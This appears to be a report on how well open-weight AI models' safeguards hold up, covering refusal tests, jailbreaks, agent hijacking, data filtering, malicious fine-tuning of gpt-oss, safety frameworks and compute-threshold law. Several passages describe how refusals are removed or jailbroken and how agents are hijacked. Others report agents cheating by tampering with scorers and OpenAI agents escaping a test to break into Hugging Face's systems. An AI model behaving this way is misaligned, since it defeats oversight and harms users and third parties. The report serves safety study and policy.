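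| Monitoring | Lets the developer spot misuse across many requests | Doesn't work, because the developer sees nothing |
| Account bans | Cut off a user who breaks the rules | Don't work, because there is no account |
| Patching | Corrects the model or its classifiers for everyone at once | Produces a new version but leaves old copies as they were |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model out of use | Stops some new downloads but leaves existing copies in use |

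Anyone who downloads a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusal training. Even when intact, this training barely slowed UK AISI's testing. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's short hacking tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but a few repeat attempts overcame the refusals.

Patching fails for a different reason. A developer that finds a flaw in an open model can train a safer version and publish it the same week, but people who want to misuse the model will keep the old one even after those who want the protection switch.

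Many people use open models through a company that runs the weights on its own servers. That company can run classifiers, keep records and ban accounts, just as a closed developer can. It can also get classifiers free. The Next Web describes one called Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. These measures will stop some careless or casual misuse. But someone banned by one host can try another, or rent a few servers and run the weights with no host monitoring the requests.

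### Tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards as well as its abilities. It ran the weights on its own servers without adding any protection, as a private user might. It tested the American models with their classifiers and other outer safeguards switched on, as ordinary customers get them.

CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious hacking requests, on subjects such as planning an attack or getting past common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and still refused most when CAISI added a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model answer requests it would normally decline. CAISI had tried 30 public jailbreaks and, for each model, used the one that worked best. On GLM-5.2, even that one tended to make the answers less detailed.

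By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused in a test where the requests had no malicious framing. CAISI gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, each asking for an exploit for a known software flaw, and counted how many messages it produced before it refused or a safeguard blocked it. Each task could run to 300 messages.

Better refusal training might not solve this, because security staff also write exploits, to find out how serious a flaw is, and their requests can look exactly like an attacker's. A closed developer can consider who the customer is and what else they have asked for, but a model on a private machine can only respond to the text it receives, all of which the user controls.

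GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

GLM-5.2 did best on agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document, hoping that a model working for another person will carry them out. CAISI tried 31 public attacks with four malicious goals, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. It then used a program that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these than the other open models but fewer than the American closed ones. This ranking is tentative because the second test covered only one malicious goal and one way of delivering the attack.

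Resistance to hijacking should survive the release of weights much better than refusals do. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 as an assistant wants it to ignore a stranger's hidden instructions, so they have no reason to remove that resistance. Refusal training protects other people from the user, so a user with bad intentions has a strong reason to remove it.

SaferAI's results for GLM-5.2 were worse. According to The Next Web, the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests on it.

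CAISI's and SaferAI's hacking results may be consistent. GLM-5.2 refused CAISI's requests when they stated a malicious purpose and accepted all the exploit tasks, which stated no such purpose. If SaferAI presented its tasks as ordinary technical work, CAISI's results would predict few refusals. The biology results are harder to reconcile, because GLM-5.2 answered a smaller share of CAISI's questions than other Chinese models did, which implies that it declined at least some of them.

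Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic still used simple techniques to get past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but weak protection against hacking requests is consistent with what CAISI had found in GLM-5.2.

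### Why CAISI's results are a lower bound

CAISI says its safeguard results provide "a lower bound" because it measured only how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts, with the model's refusal training left in place. A person who has the weights can use the same prompts and also alter the model, so misuse is at least as easy as CAISI found and probably much easier.

If a model refuses 90% of malicious requests in a test like this, the result is useful to a company that wants to offer the model to its customers, because most of them will use it unmodified. But the result gives almost no indication of what a determined person could get from a private copy.

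Outsiders can usually attack a closed model only through prompts, so this kind of test measures the threat much more directly. The test can still understate the threat, because someone may write a better jailbreak than the public ones.

A safety index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 makes a similar comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes testing closed models through their developers' services and open-weight models locally, without classifiers, to imitate a motivated attacker. The index also rewards models for answering harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first. But it tests whether refusals hold up against requests and common adversarial techniques, so its scores for open models should also be lower bounds on how easily they can be misused.

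### Agent tests from December 2026

Refusals are harder to get right when a model works as an agent, because it can act before it declines. On 3 December 2026 Arena, the company behind the coding comparison that favoured Kimi K3, published its first safety ranking for agents. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the ranking, says Arena chose 735 dangerous requests, involving hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations with AI models. Arena ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox with no network connection, and had other models grade whether the agent had helped.

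The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, but the rate varied widely between models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6% of runs, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. All 15 models have public weights, so this twelvefold range suggests that a model's behaviour before anyone tampers with it depends heavily on how much care its developer takes.

Repeating a request helped the attacker, though less than one might expect. If every run had an independent 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five runs would be:

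1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

The actual figure was 28.8%. For M3.1 Flash, the same calculation gives 95%, but the actual figure was 68.3%. The models therefore seem to refuse some requests nearly every time and accept others nearly every time. An attacker may succeed more often by rewording a request than by repeating it.

Fraud requests succeeded 18.9% of the time and hacking requests 11.6%. Agents complied 26.9% of the time when they started by using a tool, compared with 2.1% when they started by writing a reply. In 29.5% of cases, the agent took some action before refusing. Developers might reduce compliance by training agents to reply before they act, but Arena didn't test this. Agents could also be writing first because they have already recognised a request as dangerous.

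Arena tested no closed models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, covers both kinds in a tracker it launched two days earlier. One of its tests measures reward hacking, which means cheating on a task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeated each version of them five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives these results:

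| Models | Weights | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models fared worst. On this test they were well behind the best closed models, but the two worst results came from closed models. The margins of error are also wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, for example. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

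When a model cheats on a task, it harms the user who set the task, so the user has a reason to correct it. With an open model, a company could try to train the cheating out of its own copy without waiting for the developer. The company has no such incentive to strengthen the model's refusals of the company's own requests.

### Protection built into the weights

Several research groups have tried to make safety training hard to remove. One approach, tamper-resistant training, trains a model against simulated attempts to alter it, so that later attempts should fail.

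Training models to resist tampering has a poor record. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) review the tests and conclude that others can consistently undo these protections within several hundred steps of further training (a step is one update of the weights), and often far sooner. They single out a method called TAR, which two other research teams had found struggled to resist further training and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own experiments because it was expensive and delicate.

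This is probably because safety training, as with R1, mostly changes how a model responds without removing its knowledge, so a little more training can make that knowledge available again. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

The researchers built a two-stage filter. The first stage checks each document against a list of words associated with dangerous biology and passes any document that contains fewer than two of them. It passed about 92% of the pretraining documents and took very little computation. The second stage is a small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, that classifies the rest as dangerous or harmless. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list caught, which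 was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. That surely included a good deal of harmless biology, but they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

They then pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. They trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50% on the test, where guessing would score 25%.

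The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best existing protections added after pretraining.

This is the best evidence that a safeguard can survive the release of weights, but the models were small. DeepSeek-V3 uses more than five times as many parameters for each token and was trained on 27 times as much text. A stronger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology it still learns, and experiments on a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't rule that out.

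The attack was also small compared with pretraining. Its 300 million tokens were about 0.05% of what the models had already seen. By the rule of six, training on them takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is roughly $20 of computing at V3's price per FLOP. An attacker with a real budget could afford far more, so computing isn't the main obstacle. The attacker would also need a great deal of accurate text on the subject, and someone who can collect and check that text already has some of the expertise the model was meant to lack.

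A more serious weakness of filtering is that the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Many people now use models that search the web, so a filtered model might recover anything easy to find online. Filtering would still help with knowledge that is scattered or hard to find.

Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made the filtered models less able to use dangerous information from the prompt. But every defence the researchers tried, alone or combined, failed when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied documents.

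Cost is unlikely to stop developers from filtering. The researchers' filter took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. If the work grows in proportion to the text, filtering V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 77,000 chip-hours, which would have cost $155,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price. That is less than 3% of V3's published training cost. However, a developer would have to filter the data before pretraining, so it couldn't add this safeguard to an existing base model. It would also need to filter its post-training examples, or a stronger teacher model could supply what the filter had removed.

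Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. Biological weapons depend partly on specialised facts that most users never need, but hacking draws on the same programming skill that customers pay for, so removing the text that teaches it would probably ruin the model as a programming assistant. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this pattern, since it matched Claude Mythos 5 on UK AISI's networks even though Moonshot had announced that it had reduced the model's hacking ability.

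UK AISI has listed open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, along with workable methods in model training, safeguards, auditing and access. Filtering is a model training method. An audit could include attacking a copy of the model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and a developer could control access by giving defenders the model before publishing the weights. The institute thinks that no current approach guarantees safety but that several could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination. *Deep Ignorance* supports the claim about combining methods, at least against an attacker who uses only one technique.

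### When closed safeguards fail

Supporters of open weights can reply that closed models aren't secure either, and some plainly aren't. FAR.AI, a non-profit, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four closed models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. The Next Web adds that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok and Gemini, each of which works on many different requests. An attacker in July 2026 could therefore have got dangerous help from either of these closed models at little expense.

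Safeguards on the strongest closed models still fail occasionally. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past the biological safeguards within 24 tries. Arena's results suggest that attempts aren't independent, so persistence may help less than this. However, Faisal reports that Gray Swan found Astra's safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

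Monitoring and account bans help here by limiting the number of tries. If a developer banned an attacker after five attempts, the chance of success would fall from 50% to about 14%. The attacker could open new accounts, at some cost and some risk of discovery. The developer can't monitor or limit attempts when an attacker runs released weights on a private machine.

A closed developer can also repair a safeguard, sometimes quickly. SecureBio, which works to prevent biological threats, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when its outer classifiers were switched off. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated model refused every request on the test, and OpenAI released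 it on 17 November.

An open-weight developer could have made the same repair, because it came before release. But if the testers had missed the fault, OpenAI's customers would still have received a refusal, because the company's classifiers were already catching these requests. A downloaded copy has no second layer unless the user adds one, and the developer can't correct that copy later.

Closed developers can also loosen a safeguard that is too strict. SecureBio regularly gives models from ten developers the same 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%, according to a chart in SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). Most other models barely changed. Anthropic had probably adjusted a safeguard.

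The prompts include a middle category of potentially risky biology questions that SecureBio thinks verified researchers should be able to ask. A closed developer can check who someone is and give them more access, but an open-weight developer has to choose one setting for everybody. The people most determined to change that setting can still do so.

Users of open models don't have to wait for anyone to loosen a safeguard, and this can help defenders too. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models, but the models' safeguards hindered the work, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The developer of a closed model could have solved this problem by giving Hugging Face special access, but a company under attack may not have time to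 apply for it.

Repair has limits even for closed models. A developer can block a jailbreak for future users but can't take back instructions that someone has already obtained with it. The developer also has to find the problem and care enough to fix it. Alongside its results, FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, built entirely from defences that other developers already run. The developers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore have protected those models better in July with existing defences, and they can still add them. Z.ai can add them to GLM-5.3 on its own servers, but not to the copies people have already downloaded.

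## How developers' safety frameworks treat open release

Most safety frameworks require a developer to protect a dangerous model with measures such as classifiers, monitoring and account bans, which stop working once other people run the model themselves. A developer that follows its framework can therefore publish a model's weights only if the model isn't dangerous enough to need those measures. OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss was that dangerous before releasing it in August 2025. Most other leading publishers of open weights had no published framework in October 2025, and some companies with a framework could relax it if a competitor's protections were weaker.

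### From a capability level to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, tracks three capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies only if there is a plausible and measurable way for it to cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that people couldn't already cause with existing tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

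OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, that means giving someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

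OpenAI tests its models against these thresholds during development and before release. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards against misuse before release, and security against theft of its weights. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, and under the 2025 text OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

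METR found similar parts in other companies' frameworks: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, and conditions for halting. The security and safeguard requirements are written for models that stay under the developer's control, as are those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For models that could help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic relies on classifiers, access controls, bug bounties and a constant search for new jailbreaks. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer be able to make a strong case that neither the use of its products nor the theft of its weights makes catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely.

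Once a company publishes a model's weights, there is no reason to guard them against theft, and users can remove or ignore the company's safeguards. Most of the procedure therefore doesn't apply to an open release, and the decision rests almost entirely on tests showing what the model can't do. Those tests have to cover any version of the model an attacker could plausibly make.

A closed model can cross the same thresholds and still reach customers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company rated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Someone running a private copy of an open-weight model would have no reason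 to accept that overhead to monitor themselves.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make a copy of it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. By contrast, developers of earlier open models usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

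The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could collect specialised data and spend at least $1 million on computing, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. That minimum is more than three times what DeepSeek reported spending on R1's reasoning stage. The researchers used OpenAI's reinforcement learning software, which few attackers could match.

OpenAI's researchers first removed gpt-oss's refusals with an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's performance on graduate-level science questions held up. For biology, they also trained it to search the web as it reasoned and gave it specialised problems to practise on. Some of these were laboratory protocols in which OpenAI's closed model o3 had planted errors for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles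 from security competitions, with a terminal and standard security tools.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | Best overall, often by a small margin |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than the updated R1 with web browsing |
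| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Neither finished any without hints | Not compared |

The modified model scored above the expert baseline of about 20% on long written questions about creating biological threats. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. The modified model was worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even after extra training on that skill.

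OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the modified gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. OpenAI also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests another open model already scored at or near its level.

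It is less clear how far below High the model was. OpenAI had treated another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology only weeks earlier, so o3 may have been close to the threshold. Most of the tests also used harmless tasks in place of the dangerous work, and some had margins of error several points wide.

Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. This uneven comparison made gpt-oss look stronger relative to them than it was, so the study probably overstates how much risk releasing gpt-oss added, which is a safer error than understating it.

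The hacking result is less reassuring. Fine-tuning barely improved the model's score on professional hacking puzzles, and the researchers blamed general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but they would be hard to hide on a live system.

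A better-prepared attacker might have done more. The researchers acknowledge that their training set was small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and that they used simple tools. GLM-5.3 started from a stronger model than gpt-oss, but Z.ai made large gains in hacking ability without a new base model, which suggests that post-training can add much more than OpenAI found.

OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets by about half before pretraining gpt-oss, but hadn't done this for its closed model o4-mini. Once the study's researchers had removed the refusals from both, the two models did about equally well in biology. *Deep Ignorance*, which found that filtering worked, removed far more of the relevant text, so reducing the amount of biology in the training data may achieve little unless a developer removes nearly all of the dangerous part.

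Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss added little risk, but warned against judging every release only by the risk it adds. For example, a score of 60 on some test might mark a dangerous level, while the best open model scores 50 and developers accept increases of three points. Four releases in a row could then score 53, 56, 59 and 62. Each increase would be acceptable, but the fourth model would exceed the dangerous level. A fixed threshold, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, prevents this as long as the developer keeps to it.

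Open models have since come much closer to OpenAI's High threshold for hacking, which includes automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, has completed attacks on two of UK AISI's three better-protected networks. Nobody was actively defending those networks, so the model may still fall short of High, but a developer following OpenAI's rules would have had to consider seriously whether to publish it.

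### Which open-weight developers have a framework

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the research organization GovAI, lists thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks. Only two of the eight main publishers of open weights described earlier, OpenAI and Amazon, are on the list. Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba had no published framework. Mistral and Z.ai are also missing, although both had promised in Seoul to publish one before the French summit. The list does include Meta, Google and Nvidia, which publish some of their models' weights.

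That count is from October 2025, and some of these companies may have published frameworks since. However, The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and had not answered TechCrunch's questions.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, was the only Chinese organization on the list. It wrote its framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. So Chinese researchers are developing the same kind of procedure, but the framework doesn't bind DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which publish the strongest Chinese models.

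A company without a framework may still do safety work. DeepSeek tested R1 on six safety benchmarks, and Moonshot said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. But neither company had said publicly beforehand which results would stop a release, so outsiders can't check whether either one followed its own rules. They can only judge the finished model, and by then it may be too late to withdraw it.

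### Holding back the weights

Some publishers now offer a model on their own servers for a time before releasing its weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, citing safety. Moonshot waited ten days for K3 and eleven for K3.1 Pro, but these delays are weaker evidence of caution because the company also gained commercially from being the only seller.

Two weeks is enough time to run existing tests. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary hacking results for K3 four days before the planned release of its weights. But AISI didn't publish its results for K3.1 Pro on better-protected networks until December, about a month after that model's weights came out.

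A developer could repeat OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss within two weeks if it had prepared the training problems in advance. The training itself could be quick, since R1's reinforcement learning took only about 80 hours, but collecting problems and expert answers takes longer. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, specialists with doctorates wrote out more than 100 laboratory protocols they had used themselves, and the team checked them and kept 52. Outside testers would also need a copy of the model's weights, which access through the developer's website usually doesn't provide.

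Two weeks may also be enough for simple repairs, since OpenAI needed only a week to fix GPT-6.2 Astra's biology refusals. But it is far too short for a laboratory trial with novices, or for pretraining a new model on filtered data.

Before it had finished testing, Z.ai also announced how long the delay would be. Under a framework like OpenAI's, the release would have depended on the test results, however long they took. The safeguards still did badly in Anthropic's tests. If the concern was the model's abilities, stronger refusal training could address only a small part of the problem.

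### Rules that depend on competitors

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks take account of what other companies have released. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since then.

| Developer | Version | How competitors' models affect the rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model with weaker safeguards |
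| Anthropic | July 2026 | It promises some delays only if it has a clear lead or its close rivals are also safe |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may lower security if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It measures what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
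| Amazon | February 2025 | It measures what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's rules can become looser without anyone changing the text, because they consider how much risk a model adds to what is already available. Once a capable model is available to everyone, a similar one adds less risk, even if both are dangerous.

Amazon, for example, published Ergo 27 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public, and K3.1 Pro scored higher on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's announcement. Amazon could use those results to argue that Ergo added little to what people could already download. But the tests cover programming, science and office work, so they can't settle whether Ergo adds anything in hacking or biology.

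OpenAI's clause is more explicit. When it introduced the clause, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism soon after it appeared.

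The requirement to stay more protective probably prevents OpenAI from using the clause to publish a High model's weights. If a rival's High model can already be downloaded, users can strip its safeguards, and they could do the same to a model OpenAI released. The clause is more useful for relaxing the protection around a closed model.

Anthropic has changed its position further. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

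Under its current policy, version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. The term covers models that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

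A single open-weight developer close behind Anthropic could release it from both promises. If open models stay about four months behind, Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. A company that planned to publish such a model's weights would struggle to argue that the risk was contained. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations. Its plan to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons doesn't depend on competitors.

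### The case for these clauses

Anthropic argues that a careful company can make the world less safe by stopping development alone, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly warns that fixed standards could put a developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with fewer safeguards. It also warns that standards based on added risk can let total risk rise gradually.

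A simpler argument for relaxing a closed model's safeguards is that, if everyone who wants to misuse it can download an equally capable open model, the safeguards inconvenience honest customers without preventing any misuse.

Williams and colleagues object that before relying on this argument, a company would have to show that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that relaxing its own protections would add little risk. They think all three are hard to show. Open weights make the first two much easier, because anyone can test the model and the only external safeguards on a private copy are those its user chooses to run. A company could therefore invoke its clause more confidently in response to an open-weight model than a closed one.

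Open weights don't make it much easier for a company to show that relaxing its safeguards would add little risk. Suppose 100 people want to use AI for an attack, and ten of them can rent servers and set up a large open model. If a company with a closed model keeps its safeguards, only those ten get help, from the open model. If it removes them, all 100 can get help from its website. Removing the safeguards adds no risk only if the other 90 would have found a way to use the open model anyway. That becomes more likely as hosting companies make open models easier to use, but many of those companies can also add safeguards.

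The argument is even weaker for accidental harms. Williams and colleagues point out that harms such as bad health advice grow with the number of users, whatever other models are available. They also warn that people could combine two models to do something neither could do alone. And if one company relaxes its rules, the next can cite that company's poorly protected model to justify relaxing its own.

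### Whether frameworks are already weaker

The spread of capable models has led some companies to weaken their safety commitments, but there is much less evidence that it has weakened their safety practices. The clearest case is Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, in which the company gave up unilateral commitments, citing the behaviour of less careful developers. But the company said the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and its argument would apply to careless closed developers as well as open ones.

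The timing of the other clauses is weak evidence that R1 prompted them. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks with such wording in February 2025, a few weeks after R1's release, but they had agreed in Seoul to publish by then. Anthropic had included a similar clause in October 2024, before R1. Google has since removed a line that made its adoption of some protocols depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones, though it kept the narrower wording about security.

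OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause. In September 2026, after Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards, OpenAI required stronger protection for Astra. By then OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, which Constantin links to the Hugging Face breach and to Astra nearing the Critical threshold. OpenAI seems to have been responding to its own models rather than to a competitor's.

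## Which open-weight models the law covers

California now requires its largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which used to be voluntary. New York will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules for the most capable models. All three decide which models to cover mainly by how much computing was used to train them. Most open-weight models fall below these thresholds, including some that score higher on tests than closed models that exceed the thresholds.

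### Why laws count training FLOP

A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a law or policy applies to a model. This is useful because a developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, so it can work out in advance whether the law will apply, whereas test results come only after the model exists. The FLOP figure is also hard to dispute if the developer publishes the inputs used to calculate it.

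Lawmakers knew that FLOP is only a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. A recital to the EU's AI Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls training computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. More computation usually produces a better model when the methods are the same, but methods differ between developers and keep improving.

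The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 28 months before December 2026. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, it has fallen about elevenfold since then:

10²⁵ ÷ 2^(28 ÷ 8) ≈ 9 × 10²³ FLOP

A model as good as one that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would now cost roughly $1.5 million to train, at the price per FLOP that DeepSeek reported for V3.

Distillation weakens the proxy further because the student's total leaves out the compute used to pretrain the teacher. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's solutions took about one five-thousandth of the EU's compute threshold. The recital does count compute used to generate synthetic data, but that adds very little. Generating the 4.3 billion tokens in the set of R1 solutions took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, assuming two operations per active parameter for each token and not counting discarded attempts.

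Reasoning models also improve when they work for longer on a problem, as s1 did, and a model's training total doesn't include that extra computation. An attacker who pays for more attempts or longer reasoning gets better results from the model without changing its legal status.

### The European Union

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two groups. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The developer of such a model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

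Models with "systemic risk" face stricter requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of July 2026), a model is presumed to be in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies must also evaluate these models, assess and reduce risks, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and protect against theft and misuse (Insurance Journal, 2025). They had until August 2026 to comply.

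A developer that releases a model under a free and open licence, and publishes its weights and information about its architecture, is exempt from some of the duties in the first group. It doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation, but it still needs the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption doesn't cover models above the systemic-risk threshold, so the developer of an open-weight model above it has the same duties as the developer of a closed one. One of those duties, guarding the weights against theft, makes little sense once they are public, but an open release does need the evaluations and adversarial testing beforehand.

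The exemption also depends on the licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify if its licence restricts commercial use or requires separate commercial terms. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3 and has sought a share of cloud companies' revenue from the model, so K3 may not count as open source in the EU.

The FLOP threshold is only a presumption. A model below it still belongs to the higher group if technical evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. But the Act defines such capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This is almost the wording of the Seoul commitments, and it could likewise leave out a dangerous model that is a few months behind the most advanced ones.

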